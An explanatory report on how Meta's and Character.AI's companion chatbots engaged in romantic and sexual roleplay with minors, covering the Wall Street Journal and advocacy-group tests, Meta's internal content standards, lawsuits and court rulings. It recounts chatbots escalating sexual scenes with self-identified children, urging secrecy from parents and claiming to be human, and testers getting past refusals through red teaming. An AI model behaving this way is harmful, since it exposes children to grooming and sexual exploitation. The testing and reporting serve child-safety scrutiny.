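# Chatbots in sexual roleplay with minors: the Meta AI and Character.AI cases

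## How companion chatbots work, and what the Wall Street Journal found at Meta in April 2025

A companion chatbot is built for ongoing social or emotional conversation, not only for answering questions. In 2025 journalists and child-safety groups posed as children to test chatbots from two American companies, Meta and Character.AI, and found that many would take part in romantic or sexual roleplay. Meta offers its chatbots inside its own apps, Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Character.AI runs a service where people talk to invented characters. Both companies later changed their products and have faced lawsuits.

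### Personas and age safeguards

Companion chatbots run on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. To make the model play a character, someone writes a persona with a name, a personality and a back story. The software places this description before the conversation, and the model generates each reply to fit both the description and the conversation so far.

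Meta wrote its early personas itself. Fortune (2023) described a set linked to celebrities and noted that, because such models are unpredictable, a company can do little more than choose the training material and add guardrails (limits on what the chatbot may say). Users can also write personas in AI Studio, Meta's tool for building and publishing AI characters. Meta AI, the company's general assistant, is separate from these user-made characters but will also take on a role when a user asks.

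A company can protect children by checking age at sign-up, training the model to decline certain requests, filtering what users type and what the model generates, and reviewing the characters that users publish. Any rule that applies only to minors requires a way to tell who is a minor. Registered age is the age given when the account was opened, stated age is what the user says in the conversation, and predicted age is a software estimate based, for instance, on behaviour. These can differ. A 13-year-old who signed up with an adult's birthdate has an adult's registered age, even if they tell the chatbot they are 13.

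### What the Journal tested and found

The Wall Street Journal began testing Meta's chatbots after its reporters learned that Meta employees were worried about the protection of minors. Over several months, the reporters held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and with user-made characters. According to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Can Have Sexual Conversations with Underage Users*, the reporters set up accounts to represent users of different ages. Some accounts were registered with an age under 18, and in other conversations the tester only claimed to be under 18. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* reports that they posed as users aged 13 to 17. Jeff Horwitz published the results in the Journal on 26 April 2025.

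Meta AI took part in sexually explicit roleplay with users who had identified themselves as minors, and sometimes escalated it. Six members of the House of Representatives summarised the findings in a letter reproduced in Office of Rep. Kathy Castor's *U.S. Rep. Kathy Castor Leads Colleagues in Urging Meta Halt Deployment*, writing that the explicit conversations had reached accounts registered to minors and that some bots continued after acknowledging the user's age. In those conversations, a lack of information about the user's age cannot explain the sexual replies, because the age was in the text from which the model generated them.

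Meta AI sometimes refused to take part or tried to move underage users on to innocent subjects, according to TechSpot's account of the article. But the testers easily got past these barriers. A language model's refusal is just more generated text. Unless a separate filter blocks the subject or the software closes the conversation, the model generates its next answer with the whole roleplay still in its input. In its own assessment, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, also described Meta AI's content filters as inconsistent, and judged the product unacceptably risky for teenagers in both its "assistant" and "companion" modes.

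In one exchange, a tester asked what would happen if police discovered the chatbot's character after a sexual encounter with a 17-year-old. The chatbot described an arrest for statutory rape and the end of the character's career. The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and his co-signatories, in a letter to Meta from 28 attorneys general's offices, took this as a sign that the tool was aware of doing wrong. The exchange can be explained without such awareness, because the model could generate an accurate description of the law and nothing in the system used that description to stop the scene.

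The chatbot in that exchange spoke with the voice of John Cena, the wrestler and actor. Meta had bought the right to use several celebrities' voices for Meta AI, sometimes for seven-figure sums, according to TechSpot. *Meta’s AI Chatbots Using Celebrities’ Voices Had Explicit Chats With Reporters* (Jackson, 2025) reports five such deals as of Meta's conference in September 2024, including those with Judi Dench, Awkwafina and Keegan-Michael Key, while heise online's *Meta AI* gives the number of purchased voices as seven. Meta had earlier tried text chatbots based on Snoop Dogg, Tom Brady and others, which it launched in late 2023 and withdrew in less than a year after they failed to attract many users, according to Information Age.

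People familiar with the voice deals told the Journal that Meta had assured the performers it would not let their voices be used in sexually explicit conversations. *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they’re happy to make things* (Nusca, 2025) describes this limit as a term of the contracts. Either way, the tests found Meta AI doing what the company had agreed to prevent. Using Kristen Bell's voice and playing a character she voices in Disney's *Frozen*, it took part in a romantic scene with a user presented as a 12-year-old boy. Disney said that it had never authorised such use of its characters and had demanded that Meta stop immediately.

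Some user-made characters were themselves presented as children. The Journal found that the vast majority of the user-made companions it tried would engage in sexual scenarios with adults. The attorneys general noted that Meta had approved these characters and recommended them to users as popular. One was presented as a 12-year-old boy and another as a girl in eighth grade, about 13 years old, and some of the characters steered the conversation towards sex without prompting. In another test, a character presented as a high-school student in Oakland, California, suggested that a reporter in the same city meet it at a real café. It moved on to a romantic scenario after learning that he was 43.

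Here the user is an adult, so checking the user's age would not help. The relevant safeguard is the review of published characters, and it failed even after the Journal showed Meta evidence about one character presented as a schoolgirl. The character was still available two months later. Meta has since said, in a reply carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta's response on Brazil's demand to remove AI chatbots*, that it does not allow AI characters to present as under 18 and removes those it identifies.

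### The decision to loosen the rules

Meta's chatbots were once more cautious than their rivals. In a 2023 competition at Defcon, a hacker convention, participants attacked several companies' chatbots, and Meta's proved far less likely to produce sexual content, according to BGR's *Meta AI Chatbots Can Have Sexually Explicit Conversations With Underage Users*, though it was also duller. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that the team was too cautious and pushed it to loosen the guardrails. One result was that Meta exempted romantic roleplay from its ban on explicit content.

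The form of that exemption partly explains the test results. Sexual content was no longer banned outright but allowed in a certain setting, and much of a companion chatbot's conversation takes place in that setting. Protection for minors then depended on a second judgement, about the user's age, which the system had to make correctly and keep applying throughout a long conversation.

Some Meta staff had warned that the decision gave adults access to sexualised underage personas, and gave underage users access to bots willing to engage in sexual fantasy with children. One employee wrote that the mental-health effects of attachment to fictional chatbots were still largely unknown, and that Meta should not be testing them on young people. Another cited multiple examples in an internal note where "within a few prompts, the AI will violate its rules", even when the user had said they were 13.

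According to the same reporting, Zuckerberg at first resisted proposals to limit companionship bots to older teenagers. He also asked why the bots could not draw on a user's profile data or start conversations themselves, and told staff that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out again.

Meta denied to the Journal that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. Engadget's *Meta’s AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations* gives a less precise version, in which the company denied having overlooked them. The Journal based its account on unnamed people and internal documents its reporters had seen, so at this stage there were only conflicting accounts of Zuckerberg's personal role. Meta's written content standards and internal messages later released in court are also relevant to this dispute. The general move towards looser safeguards was already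 public, however. On 10 March 2025 Ella Irwin, Meta's head of generative AI safety, said at the SXSW festival that safety guardrails had seen an "overcorrection" and that many companies were rolling some of them back, though she added that this was not "a free-for-all". 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* quotes her remarks, which concerned freedom of expression in general and not roleplay with minors.

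### Meta's reply and the 0.02% figure

Meta did not deny that its chatbots had behaved as the Journal described, but it called the tests "manipulative and unrepresentative of how most users engage with AI companions". A spokesman said the use in question was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that Meta AI and AI Studio gave to users under 18 over a 30-day period, according to *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (Gülen, 2025).

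The Journal's method resembles what engineers call red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it break its rules. Such a test is intentionally unrepresentative of ordinary use, because it checks whether a safeguard holds when someone tries to get past it. A sample of ordinary conversations would be a poor way to check this, since most of them never test the safeguard.

Meta has used the same method to test rival chatbots. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* describes a project, active as late as April 2026, in which hundreds of contractors set up dummy under-18 accounts and sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI prompts about suicide, drugs and sex. Meta called the project routine safety work.

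The 0.02% figure and the Journal's findings can both be correct, because they have different denominators. Meta divided the number of sexual responses by all responses to minors, including help with homework and questions about football. The Journal looked only at conversations in which a tester presenting as a child took part in a romantic or sexual scenario. If all the sexual content arises in romantic roleplay, the two are related as follows:

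share of all responses that are sexual = share of all responses that belong to romantic roleplay × share of those roleplay responses that are sexual

Without knowing how common romantic roleplay is among minors, nobody can tell from Meta's overall figure of 0.02% how well the safeguard works when a child needs it. Suppose one in 1,000 responses to minors were part of romantic roleplay. An overall share of 0.02%, or one in 5,000, would then mean that a fifth of the roleplay responses were sexual. If romantic roleplay made up one in 100 responses, 2% of the roleplay responses would be sexual.

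The percentage also doesn't show how many children received sexual responses. Every million responses would include about 200 sexual ones, which might have gone to 200 teenagers or to a handful who returned every evening. The count presumably leaves out children whom Meta had on record as adults. The Journal's tests, hundreds of conversations steered by adult reporters, can establish that a failure recurs, but not how many real teenagers encountered it.

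The evidence runs against Meta on how hard the bots were to manipulate. The spokesman spoke of people who "spend hours manipulating our products", but the employee wrote in an internal note that the bots failed within a few prompts. People familiar with the work also told the Journal that companionship, often with romantic undertones, remained the main use of the bots despite efforts to promote travel planning and homework help. This account covers users as a whole and does not establish how teenagers used the bots.

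### What Meta changed, and the gap that remained

After the Journal presented its findings and before the article appeared, Meta blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual roleplay through Meta AI and sharply restricted explicit audio in the celebrity voices. Reports differ on whether minors could still use the chatbot for romantic roleplay. Jackson writes that Meta limited it to users over 18, while TechSpot describes a version of Meta AI for teen accounts that would go no further than kissing.

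Meta also blocked registered teenagers from using user-made characters, which TechSpot attributes to sustained lobbying inside the company. On 29 April, three days after the article, 404 Media tried to open AI Studio on Instagram from several accounts with under-18 birthdates and got an error message each time, while its adult accounts still worked. Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg the same day, and the House members and attorneys general followed in the weeks after.

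The Journal tested again after the changes and found that Meta AI still often allowed romantic fantasies when users only said they were underage, including one between an adult sports coach and a middle-school student. NDTV's *Meta Allows Facebook, Instagram AI Chatbots To Have Sex Talks With Children* reports the same result. The new limits depended on the age registered to the account, so they did not cover a child whose account had an adult's birthdate. Adults could still engage in romantic roleplay with characters that described themselves as high-school age.

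The number of children affected by that gap depends on how many give a false age. A survey by the British organisation Internet Matters, cited by The Decoder, found that 58% of children aged 9 to 12 used AI chatbots, although the usual minimum age is 13. The survey covered chatbots in general, so it doesn't show how many children used Meta's. The Virgin Islands Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs' *Complaint* (2025), a consumer-protection suit against Meta, alleges that the company requires no age verification to open an account and that its staff discuss internally how many users lie about their age. No court had tested these allegations when the department filed them.

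Meta (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in written answers that when its human reviewers examine an account that may belong to a child under 13, they first look in the profile for a written age, birth date or school grade. Users who tell a chatbot they are 13 provide the same kind of information, but in the Journal's later tests this often did not trigger the limits for teenagers.

Meta has since relied more on predicted age. In November 2026 it announced that it would expand worldwide its use of software that identifies users it estimates to be between 13 and 17 and moves them to teen accounts, even if they signed up as adults, according to MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026). *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts* (Holt, 2026) reports that Meta will also use the software more on Facebook and Threads. If the software estimates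 their ages correctly, limits that depend on account type would cover some of the teenagers whom the April 2025 changes missed.

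## Meta's internal rules and decisions, and how the company changed course

The Journal's tests in April 2025 did not show whether Meta's chatbots had been breaking the company's rules or following them. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, published on 14 August 2025, partly answered that question by describing an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The article later prompted an investigation by Senator Josh Hawley.

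### The Content Risk Standards

The document is more than 200 pages long and covers Meta AI and the other chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

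These standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child in terms that showed the child was attractive. One example marked acceptable was addressed to an eight-year-old. The standards did not allow a chatbot to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's minimum age for an account is 13, so the prohibition that Reuters quoted referred to children too young to have accounts and did not mention the teenagers who were allowed to have them.

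Other parts of the document were permissive too. The ban on hate speech had an exception for statements that demean people based on protected characteristics such as race, and Meta AI could write a false article about a living person as long as it added that the content was untrue. The rules on sexualised pictures of Taylor Swift were strict and exact. Meta AI was supposed to reject some requests outright, but it could deflect one by generating a picture of the singer holding an enormous fish. A similar rule could have required the model to change the subject when a child started a romantic conversation.

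### From a written rule to a model's answers

A 200-page rulebook like Meta's mostly shapes a chatbot's replies through training, and the chatbot does not normally look up the rules before each reply. According to Global News, Meta's standards defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products. The Reuters article does not describe the steps, but AI companies generally work as follows.

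A policy team writes a rule and attaches sample replies, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Contractors then read the chatbot's replies, often two to the same prompt, and judge them against the rule and its examples. Engineers train the chatbot to imitate the replies that contractors approved. They also use the judgements to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how a contractor would rate a new reply. The chatbot then generates many more replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Engineers can also use the contractors' judgements to build filters that check a reply before the user sees it, and to grade the chatbot before release.

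Suppose a child writes something flirtatious and the model generates two replies, one that plays along and one that gently changes the subject. If the rule forbids romance with children, the contractor has to reject the reply that plays along. Under the rule that Reuters found, both replies are acceptable, so the contractor must choose on other grounds, such as which is warmer or more fun, and may well choose the one that plays along. A model trained on such choices could learn to flirt with children even though nobody wrote an instruction to do so.

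The document cautioned that the standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" outputs. They set the limit of what Meta would tolerate. But training that rewards engaging conversation can push a model towards that limit, and a contractor who follows the rules has no reason to mark a response down unless it crosses the limit.

### Meta's reply, and the difference between hosting and producing speech

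Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the passages on children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. He said the company should never have allowed such conversations. Stone said Meta's policies prohibited both content that sexualises children and sexual roleplay between adults and minors, but acknowledged that the company had enforced them inconsistently.

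This is hard to reconcile with the document's status. Lawyers, policy staff, engineers and the chief ethicist had approved it, and it was the policy for anyone using it to label replies. If Meta had a stricter policy elsewhere, its training rules contradicted that policy, and one would expect inconsistent enforcement. Meta also removed the passages only after Reuters sent it questions that month. Stone said the company had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged.

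Evelyn Douek, an assistant professor at Stanford Law School who studies how technology companies regulate speech, was puzzled that Meta would permit some of the material in the document, such as the passage on race and intelligence. She told Reuters that a platform producing troubling content itself was "clearly a different question" morally, ethically and technically from one letting a user post it, though there were no legal answers yet.

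Her distinction matters because of Section 230, an American law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. When Meta AI generates a romantic reply to a child, no other person has posted it. User-made characters in AI Studio are less clear, since a user writes the persona and Meta's model generates the words.

### The internal messages from 2024

Some of the history of how Meta arrived at these standards became public on 26 January 2026, in a lawsuit against the company by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. He had sued in December 2023, before Meta released its companion chatbots in early 2024, mainly over sexual exploitation and harm to mental health on Facebook and Instagram. His office later obtained messages about the chatbots through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

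DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the filing, describes several warnings from senior staff. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that a product creating romantic under-18 characters for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block adults from creating such characters, because this sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, head of global policy until early 2025, feared that sexual interactions could become the main thing teenagers used the companions for, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to have that reputation.

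The evidence about Mark Zuckerberg himself is second-hand, since the filing cites no message or memo that he wrote. In a February 2024 message, an employee relayed his view that companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not be able to interact with under-18 characters for romance. According to a meeting summary dated 20 February 2024, he wanted to frame the subject around "general principles of choice and non-censorship", and he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations about sex.

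In March 2024 one employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard" for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off, and that leaders of the generative AI group had pushed back, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Their messages also described work on romance chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

Torrez's office argued that the documents show Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejecting its safety staff's advice. Stone accused the office of cherry-picking and said that even the documents it selected show Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance.

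Stone's reading fits the February message. But the message's instructions covered explicit conversation with minors and did not prohibit romance, and the words "at least younger teens" left it unclear whether they applied to 16- and 17-year-olds. The Content Risk Standards similarly allowed romance but forbade some sexual description. If Zuckerberg did rule out underage romantic characters for adults in early 2024, Meta failed to carry out his decision, because the Journal found such characters on Meta's apps more than a year later.

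The state's argument about parental controls is stronger than Meta's, but the evidence is thin. In the message, an employee was repeating what managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision. That is good evidence of what staff believed at the time, but weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg decided or why.

### The red-team figures

At the trial the state also presented results from Meta's own red teaming, in a document dated 6 June 2025. The failure rate was 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm.

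The safeguards failed in about two-thirds of the tests on child sexual exploitation. A failure rate normally measures how often testers got past the safeguards, so these results, like those of the Journal's tests, don't measure how often teenagers received prohibited replies in ordinary use.

Meta said that it had never launched the product. Damon McCoy, whom the court admitted as an expert in social media integrity systems, read the document as describing a product already in use. Companies run such tests to find failures before release, and holding back a product after a bad result is a proper use of them. But if teenagers were already using the chatbot, Meta had measured a serious failure by early June 2025 in a product that was available to them.

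The First Judicial District Court has not settled the point. Its ruling on remedies, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), relies on McCoy to explain how Meta's apps hold users' attention but does not discuss the red-team figures.

### The New Mexico verdict and the order on chatbots

In the first of the case's two phases, from 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe heard the claim that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. The jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks its sites posed to underage users' mental health and about the risk of sexual exploitation, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). It counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

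The verdict does not show whether the chatbot evidence influenced that result, because the jury's count covered all the alleged risks together. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of those risks, or who would have stayed away if it had.

In the second phase, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August 2026 that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. He used an analogy from Meta's lawyers, comparing the platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The fund has no separate allocation for harm from chatbots.

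In the rest of his ruling, Biedscheid found that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extended to sexualised interactions with its chatbots. He relied on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse the bots in this way and the dangers to users under 18. He wrote that Meta had spent considerable time at trial explaining how often teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as intended. He considered harmful use "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". His reasoning also weakens Meta's first reply to the Journal, in which the company called the tested use hypothetical.

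Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also prevent adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss a sexual or romantic interaction with anyone under 18. The requirement for minors is much stricter than the Content Risk Standards were, because it forbids romance as well as sexual content and protects everyone under 18. The requirement for adults would cover the schoolchild characters that the Journal found.

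Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents. But he concluded that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that restricts collecting data from children under 13, prevented him from ordering Meta to request personal data from children or track them, even to check their age. He instead adopted Meta's own proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient".

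Under these measures Meta must search profiles, images, posts and comments for signs that users have admitted to an age other than the one they gave. If it believes that someone is under 18 but cannot estimate a precise age, it must treat that person as a minor until they verify their age. The list does not include conversations with chatbots, where the Journal's testers stated their ages. Meta may need to use those statements anyway, since the order requires it to prevent romantic interactions with minors and makes no exception for minors registered as adults.

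The order's reach is also uncertain. Biedscheid excluded WhatsApp from his orders, reasoning that the app does not recommend predators or harmful content to adolescents. That reasoning has little to do with chatbots, and Meta AI is available in WhatsApp too. He refused the state's request for a child safety monitor and told Meta to report on its compliance twice a year, so the state will have to do much of the work of finding breaches.

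The obligations last five years, a period that pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. They apply only in New Mexico and set no deadline for introducing the changes, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company disagreed with the ruling and would appeal.

Brooke Istook of the advocacy organisation Heat Initiative welcomed the court's supervision because someone in an official capacity would now be "checking the homework of these companies". Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta’s New Product Manager* (2026) objects to a court making product design decisions, but notes that Meta itself had proposed many of the changes.

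The New Mexico Department of Justice deliberately sued Meta over its own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, rather than as a publisher. Biedscheid accepted that approach and held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim. He did not separately decide whether a chatbot's replies count as Meta's own speech, so Douek's question remains open.

### Meta's policy from August 2025 to December 2026

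Meta had already blocked users registered as teenagers from user-made characters in April 2025. At the end of August, two weeks after the Reuters article, it announced interim limits. The company said it would train its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also said teenagers would have access only to a selected group of AI characters.

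In October 2025 Meta announced parental controls, including a way for parents to turn off their teenagers' one-to-one chats with AI characters. The announcement came about 19 months after the employees' exchange about a similar control. Parents could not use the new control to turn off Meta AI.

In January 2026, shortly before the jury trial opened, Meta paused teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. This went much further than the earlier steps, which relied on the characters responding appropriately to teenagers. But teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant, and the Journal had found that it, too, took part in sexual roleplay. When they use it, their protection still depends on how Meta has trained and filtered it.

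Meta's later changes have focused on what parents can see. In July 2026 it added alerts for parents whose children chat with its AI tools about self-harm or suicide (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In October it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can see the topics their children have asked about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). The tools are available globally and also let parents restrict what teenagers do in the app, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). A list of topics leaves teenagers some privacy, but a parent will learn of a romantic roleplay only if Meta's software detects it and labels it clearly.

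Meta also reached a wider agreement with 52 attorneys general in August 2026. The main terms listed in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) are daily time limits, night-time blocks, muted notifications during school hours and new parental controls. These terms mostly concern how long teenagers spend on Meta's apps. Torrez compared the settlement with his own state's court order and told Fortune that it still represented "real progress".

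As of December 2026, teenagers can use Meta AI under these supervision tools, and Meta is extending its age-prediction software to find more teenagers who signed up as adults. The July and October announcements dealt with Meta AI and leave unclear when teenagers will get the new characters Meta promised in January. Outsiders also cannot easily compare the current rules with the old ones, because Meta declined to give Reuters the revised Content Risk Standards.

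## Character.AI: the 2025 tests, the families' lawsuits and the end of open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets users talk to AI characters and publish their own for others to use. Former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in 2021. By late 2025, it had about 20 million users.

### The ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative tests

In September 2025 two American child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published the results of about 50 hours of conversation with characters on Character.AI. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* describes how adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. They registered each account with the child's age, except the 12-year-old's, which they registered as 13 because Character.AI did not accept younger users.

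The researchers also stated the child's age within the first five minutes of each conversation, so the age registered for each test account and the age stated in the chat were both under 18. A false adult birthdate therefore cannot explain Character.AI's failures. In the Journal's later tests, Meta AI often failed when only the stated age was a child's.

For each fictional child, the researchers picked ten characters likely to appeal to someone with that child's interests, each with at least 5,000 earlier interactions. After a 15-minute conversation with each, they dropped the characters that gave only perfunctory replies or repeated what the tester had written. They kept 26 that offered ideas and asked questions, and held further conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with them. The first round took 12.5 hours, so roughly three-quarters of the 50 hours must have gone to these longer conversations.

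The researchers counted 669 harmful responses. Jenny Radesky, a developmental paediatrician at the University of Michigan, helped them sort these into five categories.

| Category | Harmful responses | Examples of what counted |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Simulated sexual activity, flirting, excessive praise, cuddling, hiding a relationship from parents |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Claiming to be human, asking for more time together, encouraging lies to parents |
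| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 | Threats with weapons, dangerous activities, offers of drugs or alcohol |
| Mental-health risks | 58 | Unqualified advice about treatment or medication, insults |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Hateful language, failure to challenge stereotypes |

Grooming means winning a child's trust to abuse them. All the conversations in this category involved characters presented as adults. Some of the characters simulated sexual scenes with the test accounts, and several told the child to keep the relationship secret from their parents. But the category also covers praise, gifts and non-sexual touch, so 296 is not a count of sexual responses alone. The groups gave no separate figure for sexual responses.

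### What the count can show

The researchers counted each harmful reply once, whatever its length, so a single long scene could add many to the total. The total works out to about 13 harmful replies an hour. Calculating the share of replies that were harmful would also require the total number of replies, which the groups did not publish, although it could be counted from the full transcripts they linked to. If the characters sent one reply a minute, about 22% of their replies were harmful, and if they sent three, about 7% were.

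Parts of the method probably increased the count. The researchers spent most of their time with the more responsive characters and sometimes brought up sensitive topics themselves. In one published conversation, the fictional boy was the first to suggest running away together and later the first to declare his love. Teenagers also abandon dull characters and bring up difficult subjects, so these choices do not make the test unfair. However, the hourly figure applies to determined use of engaging characters, not to an average evening on the service.

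Shelby Knox of ParentsTogether Action warned parents that children using the chatbots were "in extreme danger" of exposure to grooming and other harm, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*. The tests support the narrower claim that an account Character.AI knew to be a child's could easily reach sexualised conversation with popular characters. Neither the tests nor the Journal's investigation can show how many real children had such conversations.

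In December 2024, months before the tests, Character.AI announced new limits on what teenagers could type and what its characters could reply. The groups did not run the same conversations from adult accounts, so their results cannot show how much difference these limits made. The transcripts do show the limits working in several scenes, where a filter blocked a message as the character tried to begin a sexual encounter.

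The roleplay usually continued after a block, however, because the model still had the earlier conversation in its input. After one block, a character presented as a 21-year-old repeatedly urged a 12-year-old to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. ParentsTogether Action compares this to a tactic of sexual predators and asks whether the model's training included predatory conversations. It might have, but the model could also have picked up the phrase from ordinary online chat, where people often suggest moving to private channels.

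When a character presented as a therapist asked for the user's age, another filter stopped the tester from typing 13.

Common Sense Media also found companion chatbots unacceptably risky for children and teenagers, in a separate risk assessment that ParentsTogether Action cites. That assessment covers companion chatbots in general and includes no comparable count of harmful replies, so it supports the groups' general conclusion but not their figure of 13 an hour.

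### The families' lawsuits

Families had taken similar complaints to court before the groups ran their tests. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He died by suicide in February 2024, according to Futurism. ParentsTogether Action wrongly dates his death to October, the month of the lawsuit.

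Garcia alleged that the service's characters sexually and emotionally abused her son and that he came to use the platform obsessively. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped file the suit, describes the case as an argument about design and accuses the defendants of recklessly building a psychologically exploitative, human-like product and marketing it to children. Character.AI said it cared deeply about its users' safety, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center.

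Two more families sued in Texas in December 2024. According to ParentsTogether Action's summary, their complaints alleged that a 15-year-old had self-harmed at a chatbot's urging and that the service had exposed an 11-year-old girl to sexualised content for two years. If the second allegation is correct, the girl was well below the service's minimum age of 13 when she started using it.

More lawsuits followed in September 2025, and in October Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described a growing number of cases brought by families.

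Doe (2025), a mother who testified anonymously to the Senate, said that Character.AI had forced her case into arbitration under a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15. In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a public court, and the evidence usually stays private. In New Mexico, by contrast, a public lawsuit revealed the internal messages about Meta's chatbots.

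### The May 2025 ruling on speech

In January 2025, the defendants asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then allow the claim. The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, arguing that chatbot output is speech and that the protection covers harmful speech, even speech that allegedly leads to suicide.

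Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida granted the motions in part on 21 May 2025 but let the case go forward. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech "at this stage", which left open whether it is protected. She also found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech" and that Character.AI could rely on that right in its defence.

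The ruling also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for defective products. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway limited this to claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She held that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. She also allowed claims that Google shared liability through its alleged role in developing the technology.

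Sexual roleplay is hard to place under Conway's distinction between an app's features and the expressions within it. A missing age check is clearly a feature, and so are the messages that Character.AI's characters sent to researchers who had left a conversation. A sexual reply is an expression, but it is also evidence that a filter failed. Under this ruling, a family would have a stronger claim if it sued over the filter rather than the words of the reply.

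Critics thought Conway had dealt with free speech too quickly. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman attributes part of the problem to the defendants, who had stressed the listener's right to receive content without explaining who created it. Conway observed in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but Goldman points out that Garcia had sued companies, which do have such rights.

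This criticism is strongest against lawsuits over the ideas a chatbot expressed. It is weaker against claims that a company failed to check users' ages, because a court could require age checks without deciding which ideas a chatbot may express.

Character.AI and Google settled the Garcia case and several others before trial in January 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Harrison Dupré later reported that the amount was undisclosed. No jury weighed the families' evidence, and no court decided whether Character.AI was liable for what its chatbots wrote to children. Conway's order remains an early ruling by one trial judge, which other courts may follow or ignore.

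### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI changed its rules for minors before the settlements. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, according to Fortune (2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit in stages. The ban on open-ended chat took effect about two months before Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters.

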